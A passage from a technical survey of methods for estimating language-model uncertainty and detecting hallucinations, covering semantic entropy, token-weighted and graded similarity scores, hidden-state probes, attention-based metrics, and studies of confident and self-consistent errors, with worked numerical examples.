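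The classifier's error rate depends on the answers. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and found that DeBERTa classified 93% of the TriviaQA pairs and about 95% of the CoQA pairs correctly. McCabe and colleagues tested a newer version on GPT-4o-mini's responses to questions with several possible answers, and the classifier's grouping agreed with a human's on 85% to 89% of pairs.

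Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, found much worse results on pairs chosen to be difficult. They paired short correct answers with much longer ones, such as a three-word reply and a full sentence that both name Paris as the French capital. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.29, where 1 means the same. Pairs of a full sentence and a bare name averaged 0.27. The earlier checks may have looked better because a model's answers to one prompt usually have a similar format. The problem should be worst when a model mixes short and long replies.

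Hoche and colleagues trained a model that converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, so that answers stating the same fact get similar lists. This replaces comparing every pair of answers, because the model processes each answer once. Using it in four existing methods, including semantic entropy, improved the results in 120 of 126 tests. The best combination had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method.

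Better judgments of meaning may not account for the whole improvement. The replacement was trained to treat two correct answers as alike and a correct and a wrong answer as different, but its training examples never paired two wrong answers. It might therefore have learned to place wrong answers far apart even when they agree, which would raise their uncertainty and improve the AUROC without improving its judgments of meaning.

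Splitting answers with the same meaning into separate groups raises the estimated semantic entropy, while missing rare meanings lowers it. McCabe and colleagues note that the complete procedure can therefore overestimate semantic entropy, even though the formula tends to underestimate it.

### Why variation in meaning is related to error

Neither sampling nor grouping checks any facts, so it is not obvious why a model's answers should vary more in meaning when it is wrong. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, offers an explanation based on calibration. It treats the share of a model's answers that have the most common meaning as the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, over all questions where that share is, for example, 70%, the most common meaning is right 70% of the time.

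If a model is calibrated, answers concentrated on one meaning are usually right and widely spread answers are usually wrong, as semantic entropy assumes. Calibration also limits how well the score can separate right answers from wrong ones. A calibrated model with a confidence of 0.9 on half of its questions and 0.5 on the other half has an AUROC of only 0.74, because a tenth of the confident answers are wrong and half of the doubtful ones are right. Even a perfectly calibrated model can make errors that it repeats on almost every run.

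It is surprising that base models should be calibrated in this sense, because they are trained to predict the next token and no one tells them which answers share a meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues argue as follows:

1. Suppose a model gives its favourite meaning a probability of 0.7 on a set of questions where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of that meaning, until the total is 0.6, would improve the model's predictions. In a case with two meanings, the average loss per question would fall from 0.696 to 0.673.
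2. They prove that the reverse is true as well. A model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.
3. Training should already have made any such improvement that was easy to learn. This step is an assumption, although related theoretical results support it.
4. A model writes one token at a time, so it can make the adjustment only if it can estimate, from the first token on, how likely its answer is to end up with each meaning. It does not need to know which meaning is right.

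The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated on questions they answer directly. The prediction does not cover models trained by reinforcement learning, which does not minimise the same loss, or answers that follow a long chain of reasoning, where the outcome is hard to predict at the start.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two trivia and two mathematics datasets. They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and used another model to group the trivia answers by meaning.

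Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a single word or a sentence. Size made no clear difference, whereas calibration improved with size in the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues. A small model can be calibrated and still be wrong most of the time if its answers vary enough.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident, meaning their answers agreed more often than their accuracy justified. Farquhar and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so this theory does not directly explain their results. Semantic entropy can still find errors in an overconfident model if it ranks doubtful questions above easy ones. This can happen when tuning raises the share of the most common meaning on every question but leaves answers to the doubtful questions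 more varied.

The explanation also applies only to questions similar to the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, where the training data may repeatedly give the wrong answer.

Chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its working first, were poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems. Base models using chain-of-thought were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common final answer was almost always right, but many runs ended in a different one. A semantic entropy score would therefore understate how reliable the most common answer was. Instruction-tuned models using chain-of-thought were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder problems.

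To test the proposed cause, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on had to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers to GSM8K problems. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on succeeded. The add-ons failed mostly on chain-of-thought answers, which were also the ones with large calibration errors.

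## Weighted, graded and hidden-state metrics, 2023 to 2026

Semantic entropy needs several extra answers for every question, and it treats two answers as either the same or different, with no degrees of similarity. Likelihood scores need much less computation, but they give a filler word as much weight as the name or date that determines whether an answer is correct. Most of the metrics proposed since 2023 are designed to fix one of these defects. Some use the model's hidden states or attention weights instead of sampling.

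### Weighting the words that matter

Suppose a model is asked to name the ratio of an object's mass to its volume and answers "density of an object". Only "density" carries the answer, but a word such as "of" can contribute much of the uncertainty. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (Duan, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that most tokens in OPT 13B's answers on CoQA had little effect on the meaning but together contributed most of the total uncertainty.

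Their method, SAR, leaves out one token at a time and uses a separate model to measure how similar the shortened text is to the original. A token's relevance is one minus that similarity. After dividing the relevances by their sum to get weights $w_i$, the token-level score is

$$\text{TokenSAR} = -\sum_i w_i \log p_i$$

TokenSAR is a weighted version of log-perplexity, and the two are equal when every token has the same weight. The earlier answer, with nineteen tokens at 0.99 and a doubtful name at 0.05, scores 0.16 with equal weights and 2.00 if the name gets two thirds of the weight.

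SAR also has a sentence-level part, which works on several sampled answers. It adds to each answer's probability a share of the probability of similar answers:

$$-\log\Big(P(y_j \mid x) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k \ne j} g(y_j, y_k)\,P(y_k \mid x)\Big)$$

Here $g$ is the similarity of two answers and $t$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If "Paris" has probability 0.5 and "It's Paris" has 0.4, the score of "Paris" falls from 0.69 to 0.11 when $g = 1$ and $t = 1$. Duan and colleagues preferred similarity to entailment because, on a set of 120 questions with long answers, they found about 37% of the entailment judgments unsatisfactory.

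Across four instruction-tuned models and two question sets, with five sampled answers per question, the average AUROC was 0.644 for length-normalised predictive entropy, 0.653 for semantic entropy and 0.678 for TokenSAR. The sentence-level part alone reached 0.727, and combining it with the token weights gave 0.724. Most of the improvement therefore came from comparing answers rather than weighting tokens.

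Later results are worse for token weighting. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (Cao, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) compared TokenSAR with perplexity on six models and three question sets. TokenSAR's AUROC was not higher in any of the 18 combinations and was 0.02 lower on average. The answers were short, so there were few filler words to discount. The earlier study also marked answers differently, using word overlap instead of GPT-4.1.

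### Counting only the alternatives that change the claim

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, start from the reasons why a model might hesitate over a word. It may not have settled which fact to mention next, such as where someone studied or what they studied. It may be choosing between two ways of saying the same thing. Or it may be unsure of the fact itself. Only doubt about the fact suggests an error, so their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), tries to remove the rest:

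$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{probability of words that keep the claim}}{\text{probability of words that keep or contradict it}}$$

The procedure is:

1. For each word in the answer, take the model's most likely alternatives.
2. Put each alternative in the word's place and cut the text off there. An entailment model then compares the result with the original text up to the same point.
3. Count an alternative as keeping the claim if its version entails the original, and as a rival if it contradicts the original. Ignore it if the entailment model finds neither.
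4. Compute CCP for each word, setting it to 1 for function words such as "the".
5. Multiply the values for all the words in a claim. One minus the product is the claim's uncertainty.

For example, suppose a model writes "She studied painting". After "She studied", it gave "painting" a probability of 0.30, "art" 0.10, "sculpture" 0.10 and "in" 0.50. CCP excludes "in" because it would have started a different claim, about a place. If "art" counts as the same claim and "sculpture" as a competing one, CCP is (0.30 + 0.10) / (0.30 + 0.10 + 0.10) = 0.80, although "painting" had a probability of only 0.30. But someone who studied art may not have studied painting, so an entailment model might exclude "art" too, which would make CCP 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75.

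In the Sotorasib example, CCP reflects the uncertainty that boosted model probability does not capture. KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D contradict each other, so if the model assigns them equal probability, CCP is 0.5.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies written by seven models, in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. An automatic fact-checker labelled each claim. CCP detected false claims better than plain probability, perplexity, maximum token entropy and P(True). In a biography of Madonna, it flagged a wrong number of awards, while plain probability flagged a true claim. CCP scores the text as written, whereas the claim-by-claim version of semantic entropy generates 18 new answers per claim. CCP's extra computation comes from the entailment model, which classifies several alternatives for every content word.

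### Degrees of similarity

When a model gave BSkyB's launch date twice as 1 October 1998 and once as 1998, semantic entropy counted two meanings and gave a score of 0.64. Kernel language entropy, introduced by Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues in 2024, allows answers to be partly the same. It works as follows:

1. Measure the similarity of every pair of answers on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Arrange the similarities in a square matrix and divide by the number of answers, so that the diagonal adds up to one.
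3. Compute the matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which also add up to one and act like the probabilities of separate meanings.
4. Compute their entropy, $-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$.

If the full date and the bare year have a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the result is again 0.64. A similarity of 0.8 changes the eigenvalues to 0.91, 0.09 and 0, and the entropy falls to 0.30. (An arbitrary table of similarities can have negative eigenvalues, for which this entropy is undefined. Nikitin and colleagues avoid them by deriving the matrix from a graph that links similar answers.)

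Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, replace the ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order $\alpha$:

$$U_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i \lambda_i^{\alpha}$$

Raising the order $\alpha$ gives common meanings more influence relative to rare ones. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula becomes the ordinary entropy. At $\alpha = 2$, the eigenvalues 0.91 and 0.09 give 0.17. Li and Du also let each answer belong to several groups in different degrees, and build their matrix from the groups. Like kernel language entropy, the method can work from text alone.

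The Rényi score was tested on four instruction-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets, using ten answers per question. Its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.808 for kernel language entropy and 0.800 for semantic entropy. A much simpler score, based on how similar each answer is to the others, reached 0.814.

Even that small advantage may be partly due to tuning. Li and Du chose $\alpha = 2$ after trying six values on their smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, with the same four question sets as the main comparison. On that model, $\alpha = 2$ gave an average of 0.809, compared with 0.801 for semantic entropy and 0.796 for $\alpha$ close to 1. The number of answers mattered more than $\alpha$. The average fell to 0.729 with three answers, and was no better with fifty than with ten.

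### Scoring one answer against the others

Semantic density, which Qiu and Miikkulainen proposed in 2024, scores each answer separately, whereas an entropy over meanings gives every answer to a question the same score. An answer's density is its average similarity to the sampled answers, with each sampled answer weighted by its length-normalised probability. A higher density means the answer is more certain. If "Paris" has 0.7 of the weight and "Lyon" has 0.3, and the two have no similarity, the density is 0.7 for "Paris" and 0.3 for "Lyon".

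CoCoA, from a 2025 paper by Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, also scores a single answer. It multiplies a likelihood-based uncertainty $u(y)$, such as the negative log-likelihood, by the answer's average disagreement with $M$ samples:

$$\text{CoCoA}(y) = u(y) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - s(y, y_i)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity of two answers. Suppose a correct answer has unusual wording and a probability of 0.1, but its average disagreement with the samples is only 0.05. It scores 2.30 × 0.05 = 0.12. A guess with a probability of 0.5 and an average disagreement of 0.5 scores 0.69 × 0.5 = 0.35. Likelihood alone would rank the correct answer as more doubtful than the guess.

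CoCoA multiplies the two parts, so a score near zero on either makes the whole score low. An error that the model repeats in every sample therefore still gets a low uncertainty score, however improbable its wording. CoCoA needs only $M$ comparisons because it doesn't compare the samples with each other, but it still has to generate the samples.

### Getting more from fewer samples

Aichberger and colleagues deliberately search for answers with a different meaning, which random sampling finds only by chance. They start from a finished answer, change a word that is likely to alter its meaning, and let the model continue from there. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "Einstein" changes the meaning, while replacing "proposed" with "introduced" makes no important difference.

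Their method averages three scores to rank the possible replacements:

- how much the original word matters to the meaning;
- how far the replacement would push the meaning towards a contradiction;
- how probable the language model finds the replacement.

An entailment model supplies the first two. The language model keeps the text before the replaced word and writes only the rest. Because the method forces the change, it gives the new answer less weight. For example, an answer that begins with a forced word of probability 0.05 counts one twentieth as much as an ordinary sample.

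With ten answers per question, this raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy on the OPT models from 0.85 to 0.92 on TruthfulQA, where the answers were full sentences. The average rose from 0.82 to 0.83 on TriviaQA and stayed at 0.76 on CoQA. The method found 74% more meanings among ten CoQA answers than random sampling did, so finding more meanings did not by itself help detect errors. The method also used 15% to 33% less computation than ordinary sampling, depending on the question set.

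*Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, by Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian at Spotify, keeps random sampling but draws more information from each answer. When two sampled answers have the same meaning, discrete semantic entropy is zero, even though two answers are weak evidence that the model is certain. The Spotify method instead averages the entropy over every way the probability could be divided among the meanings, giving more weight to divisions that fit the sample better. With two possible meanings and all divisions treated as equally likely beforehand, two matching answers give an expected entropy of 0.46.

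The token probabilities narrow the range of possible entropy values. If the sampled wording has a probability of 0.95, its meaning has a probability of at least 0.95, so the entropy cannot be above 0.20. This is why the method can give a useful score from a single answer. The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, so the method estimates how often each number occurs from 200 training questions per dataset.

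The table shows the average AUROC over three models and four question sets.

| Answers per question | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The method can also keep sampling answers until its entropy estimate is precise enough, so difficult questions get more samples than easy ones. With this rule, it matched the AUROC of the existing estimators using 59% as many answers on average.

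### The likelihood of the greedy answer

In *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in Natural Language Generation* (2024), Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter argue that sampling may be unnecessary. They propose the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer, G-NLL, as a measure of uncertainty. This is the old sequence log-likelihood with its sign reversed and no length normalisation. The new part is the justification, which goes as follows:

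1. One can define uncertainty as the loss a model should expect if its own distribution over answers is correct.
2. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer that occurs, the expected loss is predictive entropy. It depends on every possible answer, so it requires sampling.
3. If the loss is instead 0 for predicting the right answer and 1 for any other, the best prediction is the most likely answer. The expected loss is one minus its probability.
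4. Greedy decoding approximates the most likely answer, so its probability gives an estimate from one run. Taking the negative logarithm does not change the ranking.

The approximation in step 4 can fail. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.55 or B with probability 0.45. If A has two equally likely continuations and B has only one, greedy decoding picks an answer with probability 0.275, although the answer starting with B has probability 0.45.

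A more serious objection is that the loss in step 3 treats a different wording as a different answer. If the model assigns probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London", G-NLL is 0.69, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". The argument therefore justifies the greedy likelihood as a measure of uncertainty about the exact text rather than the claim.

The greedy likelihood can do well on short answers. Cao and colleagues tested it as a simplified version of their own method. Its average AUROC over six models was 0.04 higher than that of semantic entropy on TriviaQA, 0.02 lower on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and almost equal on WebQuestions. They computed semantic entropy from only six answers per question, so more samples might have improved its results.

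*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* found the likelihood much weaker, with an average AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.76 for discrete semantic entropy with five answers. The study used an answer sampled at a temperature of 0.1 instead of the greedy one, but the two are usually close. Answer length may matter more, because the study followed the protocol of Farquhar and colleagues, whose models answered in full sentences.

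### Adding up synonyms without sampling

Cao and colleagues' semantic token clustering tries to correct the greedy likelihood for differences in wording. A model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The method sorts the vocabulary by embedding into 16,000 groups, so that "TV" and "television" end up together. The sorting happens once per model and took between 48 seconds and 34 minutes.

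At each position in an answer, the method adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the same group as the chosen one. It also includes any token that matches the start of the remaining text, such as "tele" when the model wrote "television". The uncertainty score is one minus the product of these sums:

$$U = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{L} \sum_{v \in G_t} P_t(v)$$

Here $G_t$ is the set of matching tokens at position $t$. The method compares alternatives by meaning, whereas boosted model probability uses the shape of the distribution. It leaves numerals out of the groups because the embeddings of two different numbers can be similar. The grouping ignores context, so a word with two meanings can be placed in the wrong group.

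The table compares the method with others in the same tests. The AUROC values are averages over six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The times are the extra seconds it took to score Llama 3 8B's answers to 3,610 questions from Natural Questions. EigenScore is a hidden-state metric that also compares several answers.

| Score | AUROC, Natural Questions | AUROC, TriviaQA | Extra seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
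| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Greedy sequence probability | 0.75 | 0.87 | not timed |
| TokenSAR | 0.70 | 0.86 | 49 |
| SAR | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1,262 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.79 | 0.88 | 375 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 | 1,071 |
| EigenScore | 0.71 | 0.81 | 951 |
| Semantic token clustering | 0.79 | 0.89 | 6 |

Generating the answers took about 330 seconds. Claim-conditioned probability more than doubled the total time, while clustering added less than 2% and had almost the same AUROC. Most of semantic entropy's time went into generating five extra answers per question. Predictive entropy, which uses the same samples but does not compare their meanings, took 1,007 seconds.

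The gain over the greedy sequence probability was 0.04 on Natural Questions and 0.02 on TriviaQA. All three question sets had short factual answers, and the score has no length normalisation, so these results do not show how well the method would work on paragraph-length answers.

### What a probe learns

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by a learned weight, adds the results, and converts the total to a probability:

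$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is high for examples with one label and low for examples with the other. The language model does not change. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information related to the label, but not that the language model uses it.

Researchers usually train such probes on whether answers were correct, as in the embedding regression that Farquhar and colleagues tested. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained them to predict semantic entropy instead:

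1. Generate a greedy answer to each training question and save a hidden state, either from the last token of the question or from the last token of the answer.
2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their discrete semantic entropy.
3. Choose a threshold that divides the entropies into a high and a low group, with as little variation as possible within each group.
4. Train the probe to predict from the saved hidden state which group the question belongs to.

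After training, the probe needs one hidden state per question and adds almost no computation. If that hidden state comes from the end of the question, the probe can produce a score before the model generates any text. Training needs no reference answers, so a developer could use any collection of questions.

When a model repeats the same error every time, a probe trained on semantic entropy learns to treat the case as certain, because its label is "low entropy". A probe trained on correctness could learn to recognise such cases, because they are labelled "wrong".

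Kossen and colleagues tested both kinds of probe on four question sets, with models from Phi-3 Mini to Llama 3 70B. When the training and test questions came from the same sets, the two kinds detected wrong answers about equally well. When the researchers left one set out of training and tested on it, the entropy probes had a higher average AUROC for every model, by 0.02 to 0.11. The entropy probes still did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten new answers.

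One explanation is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it and on imperfect marking. Consistent with this, the entropy probes predicted their labels more accurately than the correctness probes predicted theirs. Another possibility is that correctness probes learn shortcuts. If a model does well on one subject in the training set, a probe can learn to recognise the subject, which doesn't help on other questions.

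An entropy probe can also get a high AUROC just by recognising the type of question. BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different meanings and therefore tend to have low entropy. Kossen and colleagues think this probably explains their unusually good results on BioASQ with Llama 2 7B.

Another experiment suggests that the probes do more than classify questions. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the same TriviaQA questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained only on questions without passages.

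### Distances between hidden states

EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced in *INSIDE* (2023), compares sampled answers by their hidden states instead of their text. It takes the hidden state of each answer's last token from a middle layer and computes how these states vary together. For $K$ answers, the score is

$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log \lambda_i$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the hidden states, with a small constant added so that none is zero. If the hidden states are nearly identical, most eigenvalues are tiny and the score is very low. No entailment model is needed, but this saves little time because the method still samples several answers. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, its average AUROC was lower than perplexity's on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

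Mahalanobis distance needs only one hidden state. It measures how far that state $h$ is from the average $\mu$ of a set of reference examples, taking into account how much those examples vary:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the variation among the examples. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state vary independently, the first normally by about 1 and the second by about 10. A deviation of 5 in the first then adds as much to the distance as a deviation of 50 in the second.

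A large distance means that the input is unusual, so the measure is better suited to finding unfamiliar inputs than wrong answers to ordinary questions. The natural reference examples are the model's training data, but Fadeeva and colleagues point out that this data is not provided with most general-purpose language models. A developer who has fine-tuned a model can use the fine-tuning examples instead, though the distance then measures only how unusual an input is compared with those examples.

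### Attention to the previous token

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* presents RAUQ, a method that chooses attention heads without the human ratings Fomicheva and colleagues needed to find a useful head. It relies on the observation that some heads usually attend strongly to the previous token, and that this attention tends to drop when the model writes something wrong.

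In each of several middle layers, RAUQ picks the head with the highest average attention to the previous token. It then computes a confidence $c_t$ for each token from the token's probability $p_t$, the attention weight $a_t$ on the previous token, and the previous token's confidence:

$$c_t = \alpha\,p_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between probability and attention. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2, the token has a probability of 0.9, and the previous token's confidence is also 0.9. The token's confidence is then 0.76 if the attention weight is 0.8, but only 0.32 if the weight is 0.2. A token with low confidence also lowers the confidence of the tokens after it. The score for a layer is the average negative logarithm of the confidences, and RAUQ reports the highest score among the layers. It needs no samples or second model, and takes little computation compared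 with generating the answer.

### Borrowing another model's probabilities

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a small open model to estimate the uncertainty of a commercial model whose internals users cannot read. The researchers train the small model to imitate about 1,000 of the commercial model's answers, then feed it new answers from the commercial model and compute an uncertainty score from the small model's logits. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the substitute for GPT-4, the score's average AUROC on three question sets was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the best method that used only GPT-4's text.

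The imitation training seems to have contributed little of this. On TruthfulQA, it raised the small model's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.81. When the target was Llama 2 70B, an 8-billion-parameter substitute did slightly worse than the 3-billion one. The score may therefore depend more on how plausible an answer is under a small language model than on the commercial model's uncertainty when generating it.

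## Confident errors and ambiguous questions, 2024 to 2026

An uncertainty score misses an error when the model assigns high probability to a false answer, and it wrongly flags a correct answer when the model's probability is spread out only because the question has several right answers. Sampling more answers fixes neither problem, because the score may already measure the model's probabilities accurately.

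### Errors despite knowledge

The obvious explanation for a confident error is that the model has learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors that this does not explain, in three steps:

1. Ask a question plainly, once with greedy decoding and five times at temperature 0.5. If every reply is right, the model counts as knowing the answer.
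2. Ask again after an irrelevant introduction, and keep the questions that the model now gets wrong. One introduction imitates a child with a school project. Another describes two students, Alice and Bob, and contains small spelling mistakes.
3. Measure the model's certainty about each wrong answer by the probability of its first token, the margin between the top two tokens, or semantic entropy. Compare the result with a threshold chosen to separate right and wrong answers as well as possible.

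With Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version, 10% to 40% of wrong answers fell on the certain side of the threshold, and all three scores failed to flag some of them. Llama and Gemma models gave similar results, and Gemma 2 27B was at least as certain of its errors as the 9B version.

"Certain" overstates the confidence in some of these cases, because the threshold for the base Mistral model was a probability of 0.5. An error at 0.55 would count as certain. The evidence is stronger for the instruction-tuned version, where about a fifth of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

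Any imperfect score leaves some errors on the confident side of a threshold, so these percentages alone don't show that confident errors differ from other errors. Simhi and colleagues checked whether the two introductions produced confident errors on the same questions. When confidence was measured by first-token probability, 18% to 36% of the questions with a confident error under either introduction had one under both, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. The confident errors are therefore not purely random, although some questions may simply have one very tempting wrong answer.

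A model can also answer wrongly even when it gives the right answer substantial probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from instruction-tuned models, the right answer had substantial probability when the model began to answer, and this percentage rose with model size. The probability was spread over several wordings of the right answer, whereas in correct replies it was concentrated on one.

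These errors should be easier to detect. Suppose three wordings of the right answer have probability 0.15 each, a wrong answer has a single wording with probability 0.35, and a third answer has the remaining 0.20. Greedy decoding may pick the wrong answer, but the semantic entropy is 1.05, which is high for three meanings.

### Errors repeated in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model makes every time. They call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all match its meaning. All other errors are inconsistent and resemble the confabulations that semantic entropy was designed to detect.

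The study tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. For each model and dataset, it compared two sets of answers. The errors were all self-consistent in one set and all inconsistent in the other. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of right answers. The table shows the average AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

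| Score | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Hidden-state probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy went from nearly the best score to worse than guessing. This follows almost directly from its definition, because Tan and colleagues chose errors whose samples agree, and such errors have an entropy near zero. If all the errors and 90% of the right answers have zero entropy, the AUROC is 0.45, because the only answers with nonzero entropy are right. The drops for the other scores are more informative, because Tan and colleagues did not use those scores to select the errors.

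How much this matters depends on how common self-consistent errors are. With the averages in the table, semantic entropy would have an overall AUROC of 0.80 if a fifth of all errors were self-consistent, and 0.67 if half were. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in Qwen2.5 models from 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As models improve, semantic entropy should therefore get worse at finding the errors that remain. Reasoning may add to the problem, because Althoubi (2026) found in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that a model's wrong answers match each other more often when its reasoning mode is on.

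Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may be one cause of confident errors. Results on TruthfulQA fit this explanation. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, with five samples per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes that used hidden states.

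### Snowballing errors

In a long answer, one mistake can lead to others that the model is more confident about. Zhang and colleagues named this "hallucination snowballing". If a biography gives the wrong university, for example, the model may then name that university's city and professors with high confidence.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how the share of false claims changes over long answers from Qwen3 models, using Claude with web search to check every claim. At the start of an answer, 63% of claims were false for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 11% for the largest (32 billion). By the end, the rate had risen by 14% of its starting value for the smallest model and by 153% for the largest.

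Those figures imply final error rates of about 72% and 28%. The larger model gets worse faster within an answer but remains much more accurate throughout, so the paper's claim that bigger models are less reliable is misleading. There is clearer evidence that errors lead to more errors. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a claim was 1.71 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one, compared with 1.08 times in the smallest model.

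To test whether semantic entropy can detect these errors, Chakrabarti compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that directly followed it. In four models with up to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167. The later claims also outnumbered the first claims by nearly four to one (10,900 to 2,858).

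This shows that the signal weakens, but semantic entropy could still rank false claims above true ones. The comparison includes only false claims, and true claims later in an answer may also have lower entropy. Chakrabarti does not directly compare detectors.

The study also compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of a stronger model. At the first false claim, both the model's own entropy and the difference between the two models' probabilities rose sharply. The entropy fell by half within one token, but the difference took three to five tokens to do so, which made it a longer-lasting sign of the error.

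In another experiment, Chakrabarti lowered the probability of tokens on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. Across six models, this removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. It is more a test of the cause than a practical remedy, because the stronger model has to run alongside the weaker one and could have written the answer itself.

### Why one distribution is not enough

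No formula applied to a model's answer probabilities can distinguish every confident error from a correct answer. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.98 and another 0.02 on each of two questions, and the favoured answer is correct for the first question but wrong for the second. Likelihood, entropy, margin and any other function of these probabilities give both questions the same score. Sampling more answers only estimates the same probabilities more precisely.

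Confident errors can still be rare. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on how often they occur for questions with one right answer. The limit depends on the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer. If the model assigns its most likely answer a probability of at least 0.99, the loss is at most 0.01 when that answer is right and at least 4.6 when it is wrong. A model with a low average loss therefore cannot make many of these errors.

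For example, suppose the average loss is 0.5 and the model is this confident on 60% of the questions. Then at most 18% of its confident answers can be wrong, since 0.5 / (4.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.18. The guarantee applies only to questions where the average loss is low, so it helps little with a set of common misconceptions.

Token probabilities contain some information that a distribution over meanings leaves out. A model may repeat one falsehood in many wordings, each with a low probability. Semantic entropy is then zero, but *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that token-level confidence can in principle still catch the error. But true answers can also have many wordings, and the average log-probability reached only 0.56 on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors.

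### Information from elsewhere

Hidden states provide further information because they can differ between two questions with the same output probabilities. This probably explains why the probes did better than the other methods on self-consistent errors, although their AUROC was at least 0.10 lower than on inconsistent errors. P(True) also goes beyond the original output distribution by using the model's reply to a second question, but the same false belief can affect both replies.

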